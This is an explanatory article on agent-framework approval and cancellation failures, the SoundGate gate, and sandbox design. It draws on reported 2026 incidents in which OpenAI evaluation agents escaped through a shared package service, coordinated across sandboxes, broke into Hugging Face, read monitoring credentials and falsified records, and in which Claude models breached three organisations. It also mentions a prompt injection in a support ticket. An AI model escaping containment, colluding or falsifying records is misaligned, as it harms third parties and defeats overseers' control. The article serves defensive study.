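A control can make the right decision and still fail if the action takes effect before the decision or after the stop. Many operators leave this timing to an agent framework, a software library from which developers build a harness. Frameworks commonly let operators pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel the run, or end it after a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks and reports that none stopped everything an operator would expect it to stop.

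### Four expectations and their tests

The frameworks don't promise this behaviour in a formal specification. Khan infers it from the controls' names, the documentation and guides for practitioners.

| Control | What an operator expects | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The run changes nothing while it waits for a decision | An action on a parallel branch takes effect during the wait |
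| Rejection | A rejection prevents the action | The parallel action has already happened when the person rejects |
| Resumption | Each action happens at most once | An action from before the pause happens again after it |
| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing more happens once the caller learns that the run has stopped | An action takes effect after that |

For each test, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal the failure, and defined what would count as failure before running the workflow. The workflows used ordinary functions in place of the language model and log entries in place of real actions, so the result depends only on the framework.

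The first expectation is the most debatable. Khan quotes LangGraph's documentation as offering to "pause graph execution", which sounds like the whole run. A forum reply to MSJavaScript, in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, also describes the pause function as pausing a run. But an answer in another thread, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, describes the same function as pause and resume, not cancellation. It points out that LangGraph's code contains a deliberate exception for pauses to the rule that a failure in one branch cancels the others. So the behaviour is at least partly a design choice, though an operator could easily miss it.

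### How an action gets past an approval request

Suppose the shop's agent wants to refund $120 and email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework treats these as two parallel branches of one step:

1. The framework starts both branches.
2. The refund branch asks for approval, and the framework suspends it.
3. The email branch has nothing to wait for, so it sends the email.
4. The step ends, and the harness shows the employee the approval request.
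5. The employee rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

The email goes out before anyone can answer the approval request, so an employee couldn't stop it by responding faster. In a demonstration with LangGraph, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

Khan then ran 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request, to find the limits of this failure. All 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 actions due in later steps on other branches did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the request on its own branch.

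So the refund in the example does wait for the employee. Khan's paper is imprecise when it says that the failure defeats an operator who requires approval before a refund, because that is true only if the refund and the approval request are on different branches. In LangGraph, the shop could avoid the problem by asking for approval before the workflow splits.

### Why actions repeat or arrive late

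When LangGraph resumes after an approval, it runs the interrupted part of the workflow again from the beginning. If that part emails a customer before asking for approval, the customer gets the email twice. LangChain's guide to LangGraph, *durable execution*, tells developers to wrap such actions in "tasks", whose results the framework stores and reuses. Other frameworks store completed work without this extra step, but they can still repeat unfinished work. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* warns that a step interrupted midway runs again from the beginning.

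Late actions happen when the framework can't interrupt the running code. Python frameworks often run a slow tool on a separate thread. Cancelling the run makes the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. If a refund tool takes eight seconds and the time limit is five, the harness reports a timeout and the refund still goes through three seconds later. If someone retries during those three seconds, the customer gets two refunds.

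The usual remedy for such duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. But *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a paper on duplicate actions by agents, reports that of the eleven operations in its test environment that weren't safe to repeat, only two accepted one.

An approval request can also remain on the screen after its run has been stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a fault in which someone then clicks "Allow" and the step runs. A stop should therefore also withdraw every open approval request.

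### What happened in the six frameworks

| Framework | Parallel action runs during the approval pause | Resuming repeats an action | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
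| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it lands after the deadline |

All five frameworks that offer approval before an action had the parallel-action failure. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. The tested version of CrewAI collected a person's feedback only after a tool had run.

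The cancellation results for the Python frameworks are for tools running on separate threads. Tools that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. The timeout results also depend on the set-up. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit of their own for a run, so Khan used Python's. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had finished. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns that the limit wouldn't work.

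### How often do models trigger the parallel failure?

The failure can occur only when a plan puts a consequential action in the same turn as another tool call. Khan gave five models ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two lookup tools, and ran every task 100 times. GPT-4o produced such a plan in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The first service Khan used seemed to suppress all parallel calls for the other three models. When Khan ran them through other services, the rates were 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 2% for a Gemini model and 0% for a DeepSeek model. The rate depended heavily on the task, and on one clean-up task it was 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama.

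Khan next connected four models to LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the approval pause. This happened every time a model produced the triggering plan. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none.

The set-up made that outcome nearly certain, as Khan acknowledges. The workflow placed the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If the request had guarded the action itself, only a lookup would have run during the pause. The 215 runs therefore show how often these models make parallel plans on tasks chosen to encourage them, but give little evidence of how often a carefully built agent would do harm.

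On ordinary benchmark tasks, the models mostly made their changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once, but none of the 71 turns that changed something also contained a lookup, so Khan calls the fault latent.

However, GPT-4o made two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did. Such plans are more dangerous because the second change can do harm while the first waits for approval. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage parallel calls. When a support ticket contained a malicious instruction, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside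 lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Claude did so in 7. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make such plans more or less often.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work, two concern runs that continued after cancellation, and five concern several approval requests pending at once. None of these five describes a parallel action that took effect while someone was deciding. Users may not have noticed such actions, but the evidence for them so far comes from Khan's own tests.

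### An external gate for every action

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate first, with a label for the run and a label for the action, such as "refund order 17". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse the repeat.
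3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs the action only after a release. A thread that keeps running after a cancellation can finish its calculations, but the first rule blocks its refund. Cancelling a run also discards the actions that SoundGate is holding for it, so approving them later has no effect.

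SoundGate doesn't pause the run while an action waits for approval. In the earlier example, the email would still go out unless the shop had marked emails as needing approval too, in which case the employee would have two decisions to make. Alternatively, the shop could change the workflow so that the email follows the refund.

If the framework gives the action a new label each time it repeats a step, SoundGate can't detect the repeat. If the label contains only the order number, SoundGate will refuse a second, legitimate partial refund in the same run. It will also refuse a retry if the tool crashed after the release but before contacting the payment provider. Both refusals leave a customer without a refund, which the shop can correct more easily than a double payment.

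With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs performed the consequential action during the pause. Khan also tested whether SoundGate disrupts normal work, using 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval. It released all 20 changes the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Twenty changes are too few to detect rare wrong refusals. If SoundGate also saves each decision to disk, so that the record of past releases survives a crash, the median delay is roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

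Khan formally verified a model of the decision rules. The proofs cover any number of runs and actions, and a separate search of 74.8 million states found no order of events that broke the rules. Khan tested the actual program against this model, and 12 million random operations gave the same results in both. This work uncovered an error in which resubmitting a held action as one that needed no approval could release it twice. The proofs don't cover the programming language's standard library, the network or the disk, and they can't establish that every tool uses SoundGate.

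### A forgotten wrapper and a blocked route

Suppose a developer adds a tool that issues store credit and forgets to wrap it. Refunds still wait for approval, but the agent can issue store credit without SoundGate receiving a request. The control fails open, and no error reveals the mistake. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, though it can miss calls inside third-party libraries and calls that the software chooses only at runtime.

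Blocking the network routes makes the same mistake fail closed. The operating system lets the tool's process connect only to SoundGate, so the store-credit tool produces a network error the first time anyone uses it. The developer has to fix the tool before it can issue any credit. Khan repeated the repair tests for all five Python frameworks under such a block. The tests passed, and the operating system refused the direct connections.

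Under the block, a refund tool can reach only SoundGate, so it can't contact the payment provider even after a release. The shop would need another program outside the block to send the refund, such as the proxy that holds the payment key in the design by Millstone and colleagues. These tests didn't reveal this problem because they used harmless local stand-ins for the actions.

Network rules also don't restrict file changes, so the Python tool could still add a refund to the nightly job's list in the shared folder. Khan demonstrated additional rules that limit a tool's file changes to its own folder.

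The wrapper itself must also fail closed when SoundGate doesn't answer.

### Can the frameworks fix these faults themselves?

Maintainers could fix much of this, which is consistent with Khan's argument. While one branch waits for approval, a framework can make the other branches wait, let them act, or submit each action to a component that keeps track of decisions. That component could be part of the framework, but Khan puts it outside so that an operator can install it without waiting for the maintainers and keep it when the framework changes.

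Khan's test results support both sides. Three frameworks already avoid repeating completed work, so a sound internal design is possible. But Temporal, a platform built to resume long workflows reliably, solved only the repetition problem. It still let a parallel action run during an approval wait, and let some actions take effect after a cancellation or timeout. Its documentation doesn't suggest that it would prevent either.

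By July, the LangGraph project had closed three related faults in handling parallel approvals and merged a partial fix for another, but a broader request was still open. Khan had also reported a fault in the "sync" setting, which LangChain says saves every checkpoint before the run continues. A crash at the wrong moment could make LangGraph repeat a completed action on one computer but not on another. Other developers reproduced the fault and proposed three fixes.

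*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up from August, found that LangGraph 1.2.9 no longer had two faults from earlier versions but still repeated work it had already recorded if the process was killed. CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated completed work, although its documentation says it does not. According to the paper, a refund can also be paid twice if two servers resume the same paused run at the same moment, because each can carry out the action that the employee approved once.

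According to *Non-Blocking Human-in-the-Loop Agents* (Caldeira, 2026), a July revision of MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent pause for approval in the middle of a tool call without keeping a connection open. This makes long waits easier to support but doesn't stop a parallel branch.

Tests of later releases found the opposite problem, in which approved actions never happen. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested each request with both an approval and a rejection. CrewAI 1.15.37 carried out none of the 672 rejected actions, but it failed to carry out 336 of the 672 approved ones because it didn't reschedule them after a pause. Google's agent framework, ADK 2.14.0, didn't carry out one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived together.

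SoundGate can't repair such losses, because an action that the framework loses never reaches the gate. A change to CrewAI's own code fixed them, and all 672 approved actions then went through. An operator who installs an external gate therefore still needs the framework's maintainers to fix faults of this kind.

Some faults are in the workflow itself rather than in the framework or the gate. Deng and colleagues also examined 59 public workflows for n8n, a task-automation program, and four of them acted after a person chose "Reject". Three of the four never checked which answer the person had given.

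The shop can test its own agent after every upgrade without using a language model. It could request approval for a refund, start an email to a test inbox on a parallel branch, reject the refund and then check whether the email arrived. One attempt isn't enough to find faults that depend on timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends stopping the agent at every phase of its work, and repeating the test thirty times for stops made while an approval request is open. One of that paper's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

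## Would one strong sandbox do instead of several layers?

In Khan's tests, blocking the network caught actions that had skipped the gate. This suggests a simpler design, in which the shop could put most of its effort into one good sandbox. If the agent's code can't reach the payment provider, a forgotten wrapper or a late cancellation can't lead to a refund.

One strong sandbox is enough for some jobs. Suppose the shop's Python tool only adds up the day's refunds from a file. It can run in a sandbox with no network, no payment key and no files except its input and one output folder. A malicious script could still produce a wrong total, but it couldn't pay anyone or send out the customer list, so it matters much less if a judge misses some bad scripts.

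TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the company Coder, applies this view to the best-known escape of 2026. In that incident, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company. The author argues that many sandboxes are poorly constructed and that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder has a commercial interest in the subject, but the article tries to define "properly configured" using a published scale.

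### From limits a process can ignore to limits it can't alter

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, divides a sandbox into seven parts and rates the strength of each on a scale from 0 to 4: separation from the host machine, computing resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions, and logging.

| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
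| 0 | Nothing | Any program can connect anywhere |
| 1 | The process's own cooperation | A setting asks programs to use a proxy, and a script can ignore it |
| 2 | Software that the process can't switch off from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | A proxy is the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once the limit applies | The kernel refuses the connection for as long as the process runs |
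| 4 | The absence of the resource | The sandbox has no network device |

Scoring each part separately keeps a strong virtual machine from hiding weaknesses elsewhere. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, scores 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. georgebuilds says the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security. The shop's first design also had an open network and a readable payment key, so a better virtual machine wouldn't have helped.

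The scores reflect the kind of mechanism, not how well it works. According to TechRadar, nearly all come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests. The scale's author presents it as a first version awaiting community review.

The rule for combining products is also doubtful because it takes the higher score for each part, which is valid only if adding a product never weakens another. Singh and Guda's mediator weakened the sandbox it was added to, but the rule would still give the combination at least the sandbox's network score. The rule also leaves out whether two products depend on the same component.

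### Every permitted connection is part of the boundary

Few useful agents can work without any connection to other systems. The refund agent has to read orders, send email and reach the payment provider. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that this level of access is now routine. Anthropic reasons that better training and safeguards make failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing, and that refusing to deploy agents also means giving up more than it used to.

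Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* describes sandboxing as a choice about what an agent may access and what its operator is prepared to lose. Email is a hard case because it brings in text from strangers, contains private information and can carry that information out. No network filter setting can separate these functions. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey from November, still describes the task as balancing restrictions on an agent's permissions against the need to let it perform many privileged actions.

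The sandbox itself may also have flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model skilled at attacking software. Even giving the virtual machine a display added something to attack. Red Hat (2026), which sells sandboxing software, says that no single sandbox technology handles both of two threats disclosed that year: agents tricked into leaking secrets and a flaw in the Linux kernel.

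The cryptographer Matthew Green worries about what agents can pass to each other through permitted connections. In a passage from September that Willison (2026) quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that email, Slack or shared documents could carry such instructions between personal agents that different people run. Hijacked agents could then pass an attack on to others, as a computer worm does. Each sandbox might still work as designed, since its operator wants the agent to receive email.

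### One package service behind a thousand sandboxes

Green's example is from the OpenAI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which supplied packages without letting the containers contact public sites.

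According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, this service became the agents' main route to the internet. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in it and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories.

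OpenAI also relied on the service to keep the agents apart, which it wasn't built to do. The outside investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research found that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through it, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Training runs had used Artifactory too, and in May agents stuck on unrelated tasks were already leaving each other requests for missing files.

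The controls separating the agents from the internet and from each other therefore both depended on one service. In the beta-factor model, this service is the shared cause, and putting more agents in more containers would not have reduced the risk from it. Sharing the service also made each failure more serious, because one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone.

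The layers also lacked independence of path. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the second layer held after the first had failed. The agent then went through the package service, which had to fetch packages from outside. The gate-removal test would have flagged this route, because it remains on the drawing when the network filter is deleted.

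Independence in authority had failed earlier, on 26 June, when agents obtained administrator rights over the package service and could then change a component meant to contain them.

### A badly built sandbox?

There is evidence for the view in the TechRadar article. The article rates OpenAI's network boundary 2 and its credentials 0 or 1, based on what was public at the time. OpenAI's later report confirms that many workloads shared one credential for the package service until early July. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service that month without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take control of the underlying machine. This also shows that a control with a strength of 3 is only as good as the kernel that enforces it.

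OpenAI tried to repair the sandbox on 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had taken over the service. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than 48 hours later, agents reached the internet through it using a different, previously unknown flaw. Better configuration would have removed some of the faults, but it couldn't have removed that one while the service stayed connected.

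The incident also suggests that the taxonomy's threshold for networks is too low. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the limits on files, network and credentials all have a strength of at least 2. By the TechRadar author's estimates, OpenAI's environment would have fallen short because its limit on credentials was below 2. But its network limit reached 2, and agents still got past it.

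A strength of 4 would have closed this route. OpenAI could perhaps have installed the software each test needed beforehand and given the agents no package service. That would work for a benchmark with known tasks, but not for the refund agent, which has to contact the payment provider while it runs.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

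| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | None, according to Green |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff linked this to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent traffic made the package service fail | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
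| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Monitoring reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. If the agents had not targeted those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

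The monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, two weeks before the attack, so another sensor would probably have helped less than a rule requiring staff to stop a run when they can't explain an alarm. TechRadar identifies the same gap in the taxonomy, which scores whether logs exist and resist tampering, but not how fast a warning reaches a person or whether anyone can then shut the agent down.

The monitor's independence was also at risk by 19 July, when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI's report mentions no use of these credentials against the monitor, but agents should never have been able to reach them.

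It is harder to settle whether the evidence was independent. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by running a different command from the one shown, though all the cases they saw were small. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. These findings could both be true if the monitors read a separate record. It is unclear from the two accounts whether a monitor that read only the transcripts would have missed the falsifications.

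Most of the timeline also rests on OpenAI's own account. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but their scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's response. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls the explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible but says the public lacks the detail to verify them fully.

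### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and cut off all outgoing network access there. It also required each workload to run in its own small virtual machine. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

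OpenAI now states that several overlapping and independent controls should protect each security objective, and its longer-term plan follows that principle. High-risk code gets two separate sets of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can reach, which addresses the main fault most directly.

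The two sets of network limits will be independent only if they share no other weakness, such as an administrator account that can change both. An agent could plausibly gain access to such an account, since agents obtained credentials for several of OpenAI's management systems on 19 July.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Until that works, the control fails open whenever the person on call doesn't respond.

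Green reports a later case in which OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot through another supporting service, DNS, which translates internet names into network addresses. The run may not have had the new limits yet, so this doesn't prove that they failed. But DNS is easy to leave off a list of connections, since most people think of it as part of the network.

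### An open connection at Anthropic

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with it, and then entered the real systems of three organisations. According to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026), a configuration error had left the internet available. The models therefore did not need a flaw in a package service to reach it. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with the partner and did not regard the incidents as deliberate attempts to escape.

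Independence of path was clearly missing, because the agent had an unblocked route to the outside world. The view that escapes come from badly built sandboxes fits Anthropic's case much better than OpenAI's. Testing before each run whether a harmless program could contact an outside address would probably have revealed the error. It is less clear whether independence of failure was also missing, because an open connection doesn't show whether a second control failed along with the first or never existed.

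Detection was slow here as well. The incidents took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and identified six affected runs. This tiny share indicates how rarely the models broke into a real system, but it is weak evidence of the sandbox's quality.

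Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations, notified the organisations and strengthened its controls over such tests. The OECD summary also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

### Putting containment into a safety case

An imperfect sandbox can still support a good argument that an agent is safe, provided the argument covers what happens when the sandbox fails. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For an agent, such a case could combine alignment training, containment and monitoring in one formula:

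chance of harm = (chance that the agent tries something harmful) × (chance that containment fails, given the attempt) × (chance that nobody stops the agent in time, given both)

The conditions in the second and third factors matter. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for other ways, so the runs in which training failed were also the ones that put the most pressure on the sandbox. Testing the sandbox on agents doing ordinary, solvable tasks would therefore underestimate the second factor.

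OpenAI has estimated how its other safeguards would have performed. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from its commercial products reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked, and the monitor that now reads agents' reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in.

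These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own look back at a known incident. A successful alert also doesn't guarantee a small third factor. Staff investigated the June alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. To estimate that factor, a company would have to run drills and measure how often someone stops the agent and how long it takes.

A safety case also has to justify the word "independent". CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* claims seven independent layers and no escapes in the company's own security tests. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI's sandboxes also looked separate until agents found the service that the sandboxes shared. A convincing case would list what each layer depends on, including package services, DNS, administrator accounts and the people on call, and consider which layers would still work if any one of those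 dependencies failed.

The shop would need to rely on its sandbox more for some harms than for others. If the Python tool has no network access and no keys, the sandbox can provide nearly all the assurance that a script won't send out money or customer data. It can provide very little assurance about refunds, because the agent must be able to request them. For refunds, the shop has to rely on the gate, the daily budget, and an employee with the authority to stop the agent when the monitor raises an alarm.
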